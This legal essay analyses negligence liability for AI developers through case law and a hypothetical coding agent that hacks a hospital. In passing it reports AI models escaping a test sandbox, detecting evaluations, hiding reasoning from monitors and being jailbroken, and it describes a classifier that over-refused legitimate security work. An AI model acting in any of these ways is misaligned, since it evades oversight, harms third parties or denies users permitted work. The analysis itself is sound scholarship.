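# How courts set the negligence standard of care when AI safety practice is unsettled

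## Negligence and the question of what a careful AI developer would do

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. It is part of tort law, which lets an injured person sue for compensation even without a contract with the defendant. In the United States, judges made most of these rules case by case, and each state has its own version. The duty of care covers everyday activities such as driving and building work. It also applies to new technologies before any legislature has passed a law about them, so companies that train AI models are already subject to it. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, note that a developer owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who are not its customers.

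A plaintiff suing for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty to take care, that the defendant breached that duty, that the breach caused harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates, typically injury to a person or to property. A defendant breaches the duty when its conduct falls below the standard of care, which is the level of care the law requires. By default, this is the care a reasonably careful person would take in the same situation.

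A negligence claim against an AI developer can fail on any of these elements. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, points out that courts often dismiss claims for purely economic loss, and that a developer may argue that extra safety measures would not have prevented the injury, or that nobody could have foreseen what a malicious user did. This section is about breach. To decide whether a developer was negligent in this sense, a court must determine what a careful developer would have done, even though developers who are trying to be careful disagree.

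### The man who would chance it

The classic statement of the standard comes from an 1837 English case, *Vaughan v. Menlove*. The defendant had built a hay-rick near the edge of his land, close to two cottages in which the plaintiff had an interest. The hay's condition made people argue over whether it would catch fire, and the defendant received repeated warnings over five weeks. His stock was insured, and when someone advised him to take the rick down, he replied that "he would chance it". He cut a chimney through the hay as a precaution, but the rick still heated up and burst into flames, possibly because of the chimney. The fire spread through his barn and stables to the cottages and destroyed them.

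The trial judge told the jury that the defendant had to use the caution of a prudent man, and the jury found against him. His lawyers asked for a new trial. They argued that the jury should have been asked whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment. If he had, he should not be liable for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence". They also argued that "ordinary prudence" was too uncertain to serve as a rule.

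The court rejected both arguments. Chief Justice Tindal thought the defendant's test was the vaguer one, since individual judgment is "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". He said juries had always been able to apply the prudent-man rule and could continue to do so. The resulting test is objective because the jury compares what the defendant did with what a person of ordinary prudence would have done. A defendant who sincerely believed he was being careful can still be negligent.

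Choi applies this to AI. An unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert who both build models must know what the reasonably prudent modeler knows, and neither can plead ignorance of a commonly used technique. The standard still depends on the situation. Someone who cleans training data does not need the knowledge of a machine-learning PhD, and reasonable care for a self-driving car may differ considerably from reasonable care for a language model. Choi also does not think the reasonable modeler must adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice.

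The hay-rick was an easier case than most AI cases will be. Tindal could say that everybody knew badly stacked hay ferments and catches fire, and although opinions about this particular rick differed, taking it down would certainly have removed the danger. The chimney is the closer parallel to an AI safeguard because it was a plausible precaution that may have done nothing or made things worse. Choi accepts that reasonableness works well where a community shares norms and less well where it doesn't, and offers ordinary software as a warning. After long efforts to define "reasonable" software development, there is still little evidence that any one approach is clearly safer than the others.

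### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

In American negligence cases, the judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty of care, often before any trial, because that is a question of law. Under the authorities collected in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), everyone in California, where many AI developers have their headquarters, owes ordinary care by default. Courts make exceptions only where public policy clearly supports one. When considering an exception, the judge asks whether a whole category of conduct is likely enough to lead to this kind of harm. The jury decides the narrower question of whether this defendant, on these facts, should have acted differently.

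The judge's screening for duty matters a great deal when a third party did the damage. California courts ordinarily impose no duty to protect people from someone else's conduct unless a special relationship exists, though a defendant who put the victim in danger cannot rely on the rule that nobody has to rescue a stranger. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to split over liability for the misuse of AI, much as they have split over whether gun manufacturers are liable for shootings.

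If the claim survives, the judge formulates the standard of care and the jury applies it, unless reasonable people could reach only one answer. The jury's instructions are short. California's CACI 401, which Nakase Wade's *401. Basic Standard of Care* (2003) reproduces in its current wording, defines negligence as the failure to use reasonable care, whether by acting or by failing to act, and tells jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have behaved in the defendant's situation. It lists no precautions and gives no formula. Its notes explain that the standard stays constant while the amount of care required increases with the risk. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *13-1601. Negligence (of all persons); definition* (2025) is about as broad. It defines a failure to act as negligent if the defendant had a duty to act and a reasonably prudent person would have acted to prevent injury.

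The first question on the verdict form in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. VF-401. Negligence* (2025) is whether the defendant was negligent, and jurors answer yes or no. They do not have to write down which precaution they had in mind or how much weight they gave to any expert. Two juries could hear the same evidence about the same safeguard and disagree, and a developer would not learn from their forms what to build.

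Strict liability and products liability are alternatives to negligence. Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm without proof of fault. Courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and van der Merwe and colleagues describe them as quite hesitant to add more. Products liability combines strict rules for defective products with rules closer to negligence, and focuses on the product rather than its makers' conduct. Whether it applies to AI models depends on whether software is a product. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) writes that no state court has clearly resolved that question, and concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Even a products case can require jurors to decide what a careful developer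 would have done. If the plaintiff also alleges negligence, jurors under the New Mexico Supreme Court's *UJI 13 1404 NMRA* (2025) consider whether a "reasonably prudent supplier" would have foreseen the risk and avoided it.

### The safeguards a developer can choose among

In AI safety, a safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harmful model behavior or misuse. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, can use five main kinds.

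Safety training changes the model itself. A new model can at first only predict the next fragment of text, so developers train it further on what a good answer looks like. In one common method, people rate sample answers, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model until its answers score well with the second. If refusing to help with a weapon earns a high score, the model tends to refuse.

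A misuse classifier is separate software that screens requests or answers without changing the model itself. It blocks the ones it flags as dangerous or sends them to a weaker model.

In pre-release testing, testers try to provoke the harmful behavior before the public can. They check, for example, whether the model can write a working computer worm and whether its other safeguards hold when someone tries to get around them.

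After release, developers use automated systems and human reviewers to monitor use, and they cut off accounts that show suspicious patterns. Some also verify customers' identities before giving them access to certain features.

In a staged release, the developer first gives the model to a small group of trusted users and widens access as it learns more. Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic, which in April 2026 delayed the public release of a powerful model because of its hacking capabilities.

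Classifiers, monitoring and staged access all depend on the developer keeping the model on computers it controls. Once the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, anyone can run a copy without the classifier or monitoring. The measures also overlap, so a developer that omits one may be relying on another, and the omission is not careless in itself.

### Why there is no settled practice

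AI safety practice changes within months. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a restricted public version of its model Mythos, and security professionals complained almost immediately. Сизов (2026) relays two of these complaints in *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*, a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force found that Fable refused anything even indirectly connected with cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, a security veteran, said that asking for secure code was enough to move a user down to an older model.

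Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline within about a week of its release. The US government had imposed export controls after someone found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. In *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, Stokel-Walker (2026) used the shutdown to illustrate a standing dilemma, which is that the same tools help attackers and defenders. Fable 5 was back by July 1 with a new classifier that stopped the jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Fable 5.2 followed in November and blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic describes as equally strong (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

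So one careful company ran at least three versions of this safeguard in five months, and the figures do not show which one a reasonable developer would have picked. The 99% applies to a single technique, not to hacking requests in general. The 55% drop in blocked requests is an improvement if the old classifier was mostly blocking harmless work, as the June complaints suggest, but it could also mean that the new classifier misses more harmful requests.

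Safety training is changing just as fast. In May, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) added a new stage, in which a model reads synthetic documents about the principles it is supposed to follow before it goes through the usual alignment training (training meant to make a model behave as intended). Two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on what they had read beforehand. An expert witness's testimony that a developer "did the standard alignment training" may therefore give the jury little information.

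Whether alignment training works is disputed, sometimes within one company. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly." Writing in December for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey said that efforts to shape the character of Claude, the company's model, often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. An experiment that Anthropic researchers published in May shows the problem. They trained models on cases resembling a particular test of misbehavior. Scores on that test improved, but separate audits found no improvement, so the training had made the problem harder to detect without doing much to fix it. The same researchers found that the effects of training on other material, such as fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, carried over to very different situations.

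There is stronger evidence for optimism. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and giving in to jailbreaks. The best methods reduced the failures substantially, held up in multi-turn audits and on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, and beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. A plaintiff's expert could fairly cite this work to argue that a fix was within reach for a known failure, but it would help much less where the harm came from behavior nobody had thought to test.

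Tests and monitoring also have weaknesses. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests, which seemed perfect until it emerged that the model could tell when it was being tested. Monitors often read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

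Accidents would normally settle some of these arguments, as enough fires teach farmers and insurers how to stack hay. For general-purpose AI, the record is thin. Ramakrishnan describes courts as only now taking up the first major batch of suits, many of them over chatbots and their users' suicides, while some of the gravest risks, such as help with biological terrorism, have not materialized as far as the public record discloses. Known incidents can also be poor evidence about safeguards. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, lists changes the company had already made. The models in those cases were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards for testing, so the break-ins provide almost no evidence of how often the safeguards would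 have worked.

AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) concludes that relying heavily on tort suits is premature, because norms are still forming and judges without deep technical knowledge could steer the industry in unintended ways. This is a policy argument for legislators, but a court has to decide an injured plaintiff's case even if the field hasn't yet agreed on norms.

### A coding agent and a hospital

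Suppose a developer releases a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on a user's instructions. The agent has no classifier to screen requests for help with hacking, though some rival developers use one. These classifiers block some legitimate work by security professionals, and experts dispute how many dangerous requests they catch. A customer uses the agent to break into a hospital's computer systems, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence.

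Van der Merwe and colleagues give a similar example, in which a company releases a model without checking carefully for misuse and a criminal uses it to build a destructive worm. They assume that the missing safeguards are "reasonably effective" and would have stopped the criminal. In the hospital example, the two sides dispute whether the missing safeguards would have worked.

If the judge finds a duty, and causation and damage are not in issue, the hospital will point to the rivals that use the classifier, and the developer can answer that only some do. Neither point is decisive, because since *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, American courts have treated an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care rather than its definition. The hospital may also say the classifier cost little compared with the damage a break-in can do. Lawyers often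 put this argument in terms of the Hand formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the probability and size of the loss. The developer will reply that nobody knows the probability, and that each blocked request from a security professional may leave some other system, perhaps another hospital's, less well defended.

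## Identifying the precaution that was left out

To win, the hospital has to identify a specific step that the developer should have taken but did not, because persuading the jury that the developer was generally careless is not enough. Lawyers call this step the untaken precaution. Mark Grady, a law professor at UCLA, put it at the center of negligence analysis in a 1989 article, *Untaken Precautions*. On Grady's account, courts decide whether the defendant should have taken the particular step the plaintiff proposes, not how safe the business should have been overall. The plaintiff's choice therefore determines what both sides and their experts have to argue about.

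The omitted precaution must have been available to the defendant at the time, worth taking, and capable of preventing this harm. *The (Hidden) Risk of Opportunistic Precautions* (Guttel, 2007) quotes a shorter formula from Bruce Chapman, that some untaken precaution would have prevented the injury and was reasonable to require.

A defendant can hardly take a precaution that nobody yet knows is necessary. In *Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks*, an English case from 1856, a water company's fire hydrants had plugs that needed to pop out when water froze beneath them. During an exceptionally cold spell, ice crusted over the plugs and the plaintiff's house flooded. Clearing the ice would have been simple, and the jury found for the plaintiff, but the appeal court entered judgment for the company. Grady (2019) recounts in *The American Negligence Rule* that the system was new and the company had no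 experience of how it behaved in such cold. An AI developer could make a similar argument about a model's first months in use.

Under the traditional but-for test, described in *Marginal Causation and Injurer Shirking* (Grady 2015), the plaintiff must show that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the injury. If the best evidence is that a classifier would have had a 45% chance of stopping the break-in, the hospital recovers nothing, although at 55% it would recover its full loss. Some critics would replace this test with proportional liability, under which the developer would pay 45% of the loss in the first case. The choice between these rules matters a great deal for safeguards whose success rates nobody knows to within ten percentage points.

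A plaintiff who cannot name a suitable precaution that the defendant left out may lose without a jury deciding the case. Grady lists the plaintiff's failure to name one among the grounds on which American judges enter judgment for the defendant as a matter of law. The exception is when the accident itself is evidence of negligence.

### One break-in, four possible precautions

The most obvious precaution for the hospital to name is the classifier. Some rivals already use one, so the developer can hardly deny that it was available. The hospital still has to show that a classifier would have stopped this customer, and the agent's logs may help. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes that courts treat the interaction log, the record of what the user asked and what the agent did, as the main evidence in cases about AI agents. An expert could run the customer's logged requests through a classifier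 like the rivals' and see whether it flagged them. But users can reword a refused request and try again, and the log doesn't show what this customer would have done after a refusal. The hospital also has to justify the classifier despite its main drawback, the legitimate security work it would have blocked.

More testing before release is easier to defend as reasonable but harder to connect to the break-in, because testing alone would not have stopped it. The hospital would have to show that further tests would have revealed the danger, that the developer would have acted on the results, and that its action would have stopped the customer. Suppose jurors put those chances at 80%, 70% and 70%, each assuming the earlier steps happened. The chance of all three is then about 39%, which is below the threshold even though each step was likely. If the developer already knew that its agent could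 break into networks, another test would have added little.

Whether an identity check would have worked depends on who the customer was. It might well have stopped a criminal using an invented name and a stolen credit card, but a rogue employee of a real security firm would have passed. Jurors have to consider all the customers the developer might have had when deciding whether the check was worth requiring, but only this customer when deciding whether it would have prevented the harm.

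If the precaution left out was a delayed or staged release, the hospital can argue that the customer would not have had the agent at all. The developer's best answer may be that the customer would have used another company's agent. Ramakrishnan cites an April 2026 prediction by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that other companies would soon match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model and that Chinese open-source models would do so within a year and a half. A delay by one company would have achieved less if the customer had more substitutes to choose from.

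A delay can also prevent an injury only by coincidence. In *Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch*, a Pennsylvania case from 1899, a tree fell on a streetcar whose driver had been speeding. At a lawful speed the car would not have been under the tree, but the court refused to hold the speeding against the driver because it had put the car there only by chance. Similarly, a one-month delay would have prevented a break-in that happened in the first month, but this helps the hospital only if it can say what the developer would have done with the month, such as finishing a classifier or giving hospitals time to fix the weaknesses the agent could exploit. Without such a purpose, the delay might only have postponed the attack.

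These requirements are in tension. Suppose the hospital complains that the developer's terms of use did not forbid hacking. Adding that sentence would have cost nothing, but it would not have stopped a criminal. Suppose instead the hospital argues that nobody should sell an agent that can write code. That would have prevented the break-in, but it would also have deprived everyone else of everything useful the agent does, and few juries would call it reasonable. A good plaintiff's lawyer therefore looks for the smallest step that would probably have prevented the break-in. The lawyer can combine steps, such as a classifier and human review of flagged accounts, though each addition raises the cost that the hospital has to justify. The lawyer can also offer several precautions as alternatives, since jurors using a verdict form like California's do not have to state which one they accepted.

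The choice of precaution can also affect how forgiving the jury is. Grady separates durable precautions, such as a spark arrester on a locomotive, from nondurable ones that people must repeat, such as checking a blind spot before every lane change. American juries often forgive lapses in nondurable precautions. Grady's examples include surgical teams that leave a sponge in a patient and pharmacists who hand over the wrong drug, and he finds judges increasingly willing to let such verdicts stand. A classifier is a durable precaution, while reading each alert from a monitoring system is a nondurable one. A hospital that builds its case on one missed alert among thousands therefore risks having the jury forgive the lapse, although jurors may be less forgiving of a large company than of a tired pharmacist.

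The developer can't avoid the problem by arguing that it had more safeguards than its rivals. New safety technology can make a court more likely to treat an accident as negligent rather than unavoidable (Grady, *Unavoidable Accident*, 2009). Monitoring is a plausible AI example. Once a developer installs a monitoring system, plaintiffs can look for alerts that the developer missed. A developer that installs no system is still exposed, because plaintiffs can cite the missing system as the untaken precaution.

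### When no known safeguard would have worked

In a different version of the case, the customer asks the agent for something harmless, such as a report on hospital waiting times, and the agent breaks into the hospital's systems on its own initiative to get the data. The developer's tests gave no sign that it would do this, and no known method of training or monitoring would have reliably prevented it. Autonomous break-ins have already happened. Ramakrishnan mentions a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a contained testing environment and hacked another company's online database.

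Gabriel Weil, a law professor who works on AI governance, argues in a July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, that a hospital in this position has no negligence claim. Ramakrishnan sets out this argument before answering it. According to Weil, negligence courts look at marginal precautions, the extra steps a defendant could have added to what it was already doing. They do not hold a defendant liable for choosing a dangerous activity if the defendant carries it out carefully. However, some AI failures come from emergent behaviors, which nobody designed and which current science can neither predict nor prevent. Weil concludes that negligence "has no purchase" on those failures because a court cannot identify a reasonable precaution that the defendant left out.

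*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) compares AI cases to car accidents. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, courts look at whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. They do not consider whether the trip was worth the risk to other people, or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects courts to be similarly narrow with AI, examining whether a company used well-established alignment techniques but not whether it should have built a system with such capabilities when so little is known about making it safe.

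Weil's remedy is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development with blasting dynamite or keeping a tiger. Under strict liability, the hospital would not have to identify an omitted precaution, but courts would have to extend a category they have kept small. Ramakrishnan notes that the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of case law published by the American Law Institute, excludes any activity in common usage from that category. As more companies release frontier models, it becomes harder to call developing them uncommon.

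### Can the release itself be the breach?

Ramakrishnan replies that the hospital can point to the decision to release the model. If a developer knows that a substantial risk remains and cannot reduce it, a jury can find that a careful developer would not have released the model.

The dispute depends partly on a distinction economists make between care level, which is how carefully a person does something each time, and activity level, which is how much they do it, if at all. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles put more pedestrians at risk, but if the driver drives well, hardly any judge would let a jury find the detour negligent. Under strict liability, the driver would pay for any accident on the way, and so would have a reason to consider whether the scenery is worth the risk.

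Weil and Ramakrishnan agree about cases like this one but disagree about whether a release resembles the detour. Ramakrishnan argues that a release can be described either as too much releasing or as a lack of care in releasing models, and finds the second description more natural. That seems right for a single release. A company decides to release a particular model on a particular date, usually with test results available, and jurors can examine that decision much as they would a decision to sell a ladder. The activity-level description fits better when the complaint is about the pace of the whole industry. Weil's criticism still has force there, because an injured person would struggle to show that the harm happened because developers released twelve powerful models in a year rather than six.

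Ramakrishnan also cites cases in which judges treated the decision to proceed at all as a possible breach. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a woman had died after taking the diet drug Redux. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court described a drug company's duty as a continuum, running from a warning, through a stronger warning, to not selling the drug or taking it off the market. The case is good authority that the decision to sell can itself be negligent. But the court was describing a drug that the company knew, or should have known, was "too harmful to be used by anyone." A coding agent that thousands of programmers use without incident does not fit that description, even if it occasionally causes severe harm.

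*Bolton v. Stone* (1951) supports the principle, but its result is less helpful. A ball hit out of an English cricket ground struck a woman on the road outside. Lord Reid wrote that if cricket could not be played on a ground without creating a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all." He also thought that the difficulty of taking precautions should not count in the club's favor, which is very close to what Ramakrishnan needs. But the club won because players had hit balls onto the road only a handful of times in some thirty years, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered the risk too small to require the club to do anything. A plaintiff who relies on *Bolton* therefore has to prove that the risk was substantial, which may be the hardest thing to prove about a behavior that never appeared in testing.

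Some authority also supports Weil. Ramakrishnan quotes a comment in the Third Restatement that when a plaintiff claims that merely making a product was negligent, a court may weigh competing social concerns and decide that the manufacturer owed no duty. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts sometimes do this, either because they doubt their own competence or because they defer to social norms. He answers that society accepts the ordinary risks of driving but has not accepted the release of AI systems whose makers can't predict or control them. His answer is a prediction about how judges will rule, and it is plausible for a model that steals on its own initiative but less so for one whose worst behavior is rare and whose uses are already part of ordinary working life.

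Ramakrishnan found no case over a model's dangerously misaligned behavior in which the developer argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented what the model did. Each developer said that it had taken reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did in the Raine suit over a teenager's suicide. Defense lawyers may well think that jurors would react badly to the first argument, and Ramakrishnan expects it would invite punitive damages, which courts add to punish outrageous conduct. But this is limited evidence of lawyers' views, because there have been few cases and a developer that can point to its safety testing has no need to say that testing was futile. Yao describes a related California statute, AB 316, which bars developers from relying on an AI system's autonomy as a standalone defense.

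That leaves Weil's premise about behavior that science cannot predict or prevent. Being unable to prevent a behavior does not excuse a developer that knew about the danger, because it could have withheld the model. Being unable to predict it is a better defense, because *Lance* required the company to have actual or constructive knowledge (what it should have known). The strength of that defense depends on how specific the prediction has to be. Hardly anyone could have predicted that this agent would break into this hospital for waiting-time data, but many people could have predicted that some agents would break rules to finish a task. Yao discusses the argument that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class, and accepts it as a reason to find a duty of care but not as a way to divide fault between a developer and a user. If courts accept foresight at that general level, releasing the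 model can be the breach even when the particular failure was a surprise. If they require something more specific, Weil is right that the hospital's negligence claim fails, even under Ramakrishnan's theory.

Not releasing the agent is also a very large precaution to demand. A hospital would have to argue that the agent's risks outweighed its benefits to everybody, including users who were never in court. Elsewhere in the same article, Ramakrishnan gives those benefits as one of his main reasons for preferring negligence to strict liability, and he suggests that judges may often need to dismiss claims early where liability would discourage useful capabilities. His main worry there is third parties misusing models, so a release claim would probably be weaker for the hospital whose attacker was a customer than for the hospital that the agent attacked unprompted.

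A more modest precaution may do better, such as releasing the agent to fewer people or without the freedom to connect to outside systems. *Lance*'s continuum leaves room for such intermediate steps, which are much less burdensome than withholding the agent from everyone. They also make Weil's hard case rarer than it first appears, because a company that cannot fix a behavior can often still limit where that behavior does damage.

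### The plaintiff who cannot name a precaution

A different hospital might be unable to say what went wrong. The developer may have left out a good precaution, but the evidence is in the developer's files and the hospital's lawyers don't understand the technology. Weil gives the example of an AI agent that a user tells to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. Its victims would have to prove that the developer failed to adopt a specific measure that would have prevented this, which, Weil writes, "may not be possible."

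When a plaintiff cannot identify the precaution that was left out, the old doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself") lets a jury infer negligence from the accident. In *Byrne v. Boadle*, an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's warehouse onto a man walking past. The man could not say who had dropped it or what they should have done differently. The court let him recover damages anyway, reasoning that barrels do not roll out of warehouses unless somebody has been negligent.

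American courts use more than one version of the doctrine. The older version requires the plaintiff to show that something under the defendant's exclusive control caused the injury. The Third Restatement's version drops the control requirement, and courts instead consider whether accidents of this type ordinarily result from negligence by a class of actors that includes the defendant. Ramakrishnan thinks control does little to separate careful AI developers from careless ones. Control is also an awkward test for AI because users write the instructions and other companies often build products on top of the model. He finds the Third Restatement's version better, though too vague to guide a trial court.

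The word "ordinarily" causes further difficulty. Suppose that 20 of 100 model releases are careless and 80 are careful. If 10% of the careless releases and 5% of the careful ones lead to a serious malfunction, there will be two malfunctions from careless releases and four from careful ones. A plaintiff injured by one of the six would have only a one-in-three chance of facing a careless developer, so the malfunction alone would not make negligence more likely than not. If only 0.5% of careful releases led to a malfunction, the chance would rise to about 83%. Flour barrels are like the second case, since careful warehouses almost never drop one. Nobody knows which case AI resembles. Careful companies have certainly released models that went on to misbehave, and testing is less reliable when a model can tell that it is being tested.

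### A malfunction doctrine for AI models

Ramakrishnan proposes a more specific rule for AI, which would let a plaintiff put the question of breach to the jury with no evidence beyond a model's clear malfunction. The rule is based on products liability, where many states already let a plaintiff use an obvious malfunction as circumstantial evidence of a defect. Ramakrishnan would extend this idea to negligence so that it also covers harm from models a company has never sold, such as those it uses internally.

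The rule depends on what counts as a malfunction, and Ramakrishnan offers several definitions. A court could ask whether the model did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort (a deliberate wrong such as fraud) if a human had done it, or whether the behavior violated society's clear expectations of safety. It could also compare the behavior with the developer's specific intentions for the model, including any that the developer was negligent not to have. He would also accept leaving the term undefined for a while, as American courts did with "defect" in the early years of products liability.

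An AI system has not malfunctioned just because it was wrong. A medical chatbot that invents plainly false information has malfunctioned, but one that suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be mistaken has not, even if the patient dies. In that second case, the patient's family would have to prove negligence in the usual way. The crime test clearly covers the agent that broke into the hospital for waiting-time data. The agent that broke in because a customer told it to is a harder case. The test seems to cover it too, since a human employee who did the same would also be committing a crime, but Ramakrishnan is generally wary of liability for misuse.

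The rule has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, the malfunction satisfies the plaintiff's burden of production, the duty to offer enough evidence for a jury to consider. The jury may then infer that the developer was negligent but does not have to. In the stronger form, the burden of persuasion moves to the developer, so the jury must find for the plaintiff on breach unless the developer proves that it more likely than not took reasonable care.

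In many lawsuits the choice between these forms would make little difference, because the evidence clearly favors one side. The choice may matter more in AI cases. If experts disagree about whether a safeguard works, jurors may find the evidence evenly balanced, and then the party with the burden of persuasion loses. That party is still the plaintiff under the weaker form, but under the stronger form it is the developer, which would have to pay damages because the experts had not resolved their disagreement.

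Ramakrishnan defends the inference by arguing that an egregious malfunction strongly suggests the developer either left out a specific precaution that would have revealed a very significant risk, or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. But the developer may also have tested sensibly without the behavior showing up. Ramakrishnan allows for this when he calls the malfunction powerful evidence "if not conclusive," and the invented figures above depend on an assumption about how often it happens. The weaker form handles this possibility better, since a developer can describe its testing and the jury can decline to draw the inference.

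He also makes a practical argument. He expects plaintiffs in the worst cases to find evidence of negligence eventually, but the search is expensive and lowers the value of a settlement, and expert witnesses independent of the industry may be hard to find. The doctrine would help these plaintiffs more than the hospital in Weil's hard case, where there was no safeguard to find. The hospital would get to the jury, but the developer would show that no safeguard would have worked, and the argument would return to whether the developer should have released the model. Under the stronger form of the doctrine, the developer would have to prove that releasing the model was reasonable.

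The main objection is that the doctrine comes close to strict liability. Ramakrishnan concedes that it would move negligence in that direction, and that plaintiffs who can rely on the malfunction have less reason to investigate a company's decisions and make them public than plaintiffs who must prove fault. He replies that it is unfair to make a person with a good claim pay for an investigation that benefits everyone else, and that plaintiffs will still look for evidence of misconduct because it increases damages. Under either form of the doctrine, he writes, a developer would keep a "meaningful (albeit small)" chance of persuading a jury that it took reasonable care. In the catastrophic cases he is discussing, the practical difference from strict liability could be slight.

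Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, goes further by not accepting evidence of careful testing as a defense. It has a similar trigger, conduct by an AI system that would be a tort if a human did it. The developer is liable if neither the user nor a company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026), Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, identifies a problem with how strict products liability defines a malfunction. The Third Restatement treats a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer intended. This works well enough for most products. For example, a safety device that meets its specifications but fails to save someone has not malfunctioned. AI developers, however, tend to state their safety aims as outcomes, such as "do not crash"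 or "filter harmful content." Every harm that gets past the safeguard is then a departure from what the developer intended, however well designed the safeguard is. Geistfeld calls the result a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

Ramakrishnan's definition based on the developer's intentions has the same weakness. A developer that trains its agent never to break into computer systems has announced an intention that the agent will sometimes violate. Adding the intentions a developer was negligent not to have stops a careless company from avoiding liability by setting low goals, but it doesn't help a careful one. Geistfeld would return to what consumers expect. People who have been adequately warned don't expect a product to be free of all risk, so a harm that AI causes is not automatically a malfunction. This works better for customers than for the hospital, which bought nothing and received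 no warning. Ramakrishnan therefore refers to society's expectations. The two may have to settle the point between them, since The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists both as reporters, or lead drafters, of the American Law Institute's principles on liability for physical harm from AI.

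## Industry custom and The T.J. Hooper

Once the hospital has named a precaution, both sides will want the jury to hear what other developers were doing. Custom is what firms in a trade usually do, whether or not it is written down. A defendant can cite custom in its defense if it did as much as its rivals, and a plaintiff can cite it as evidence of carelessness if the defendant did less.

Courts have disagreed about how much weight industry custom deserves. Rothman (2007), in an article on custom in intellectual property, identifies three positions in tort law: following custom is a complete defense, no defense, or some evidence of reasonable care. American courts now take the third position for ordinary businesses.

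### From Titus to Behymer

In *Titus v. Bradford* (1890), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court treated custom as a complete defense after a brakeman died on a narrow-gauge railroad. The railroad regularly carried car bodies built for wider track on its own narrow trucks, the wheeled frames under a car. When a body did not fit, workers put hardwood blocks beneath it and fastened them with telegraph wire. Justice Mitchell found no evidence of negligence. The plaintiff's own witnesses had described the method as normal, and none had called it dangerous, though one "had his doubts."

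Mitchell went further and said that even a dangerous method was not negligent if it was the usual one, because the "unbending test" was the ordinary usage of the business. Juries could judge individual conduct, but they could not "dictate the customs or control the business of the community." He quoted an earlier decision about a saw that lacked a protective attachment called a spreader. The court there had held that it was not enough for "some persons" to regard the spreader as a valuable safeguard, because the test was general use. Under this rule, a developer without a misuse classifier would win if most of its rivals had none.

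Some courts had gone to the other extreme. In *Mayhew v. Sullivan Mining Co.* (1884), a man working in a Maine mine fell through an unguarded ladder hole. The state's highest court refused to let the company prove that other mines left such holes unguarded, because a practice can be careless even if every mine follows it.

The lasting position came from another brakeman's case. In February 1899, at Big Sandy, Texas, a conductor ordered a brakeman named Behymer onto the icy roofs of some freight cars to let off the brakes. Everyone involved knew about the ice. The engine picked up the cars and stopped suddenly. The jerk upset Behymer's balance, his trousers caught on a projecting nail, and he fell between the cars. The railroad wanted the judge to rule that its liability depended on whether the crew had handled the train in the usual way.

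In *Texas and Pacific Railway Company v. Behymer*, Justice Holmes (1903) wrote for the US Supreme Court, "What usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done," but reasonable prudence sets the standard whether or not people usually meet it. He thought the point needed no discussion. Holmes accepted that freight trains bump and jerk and that nobody can ordinarily complain of it. But a jury could still find that this crew should have stopped gently, because it knew a man was standing on ice.

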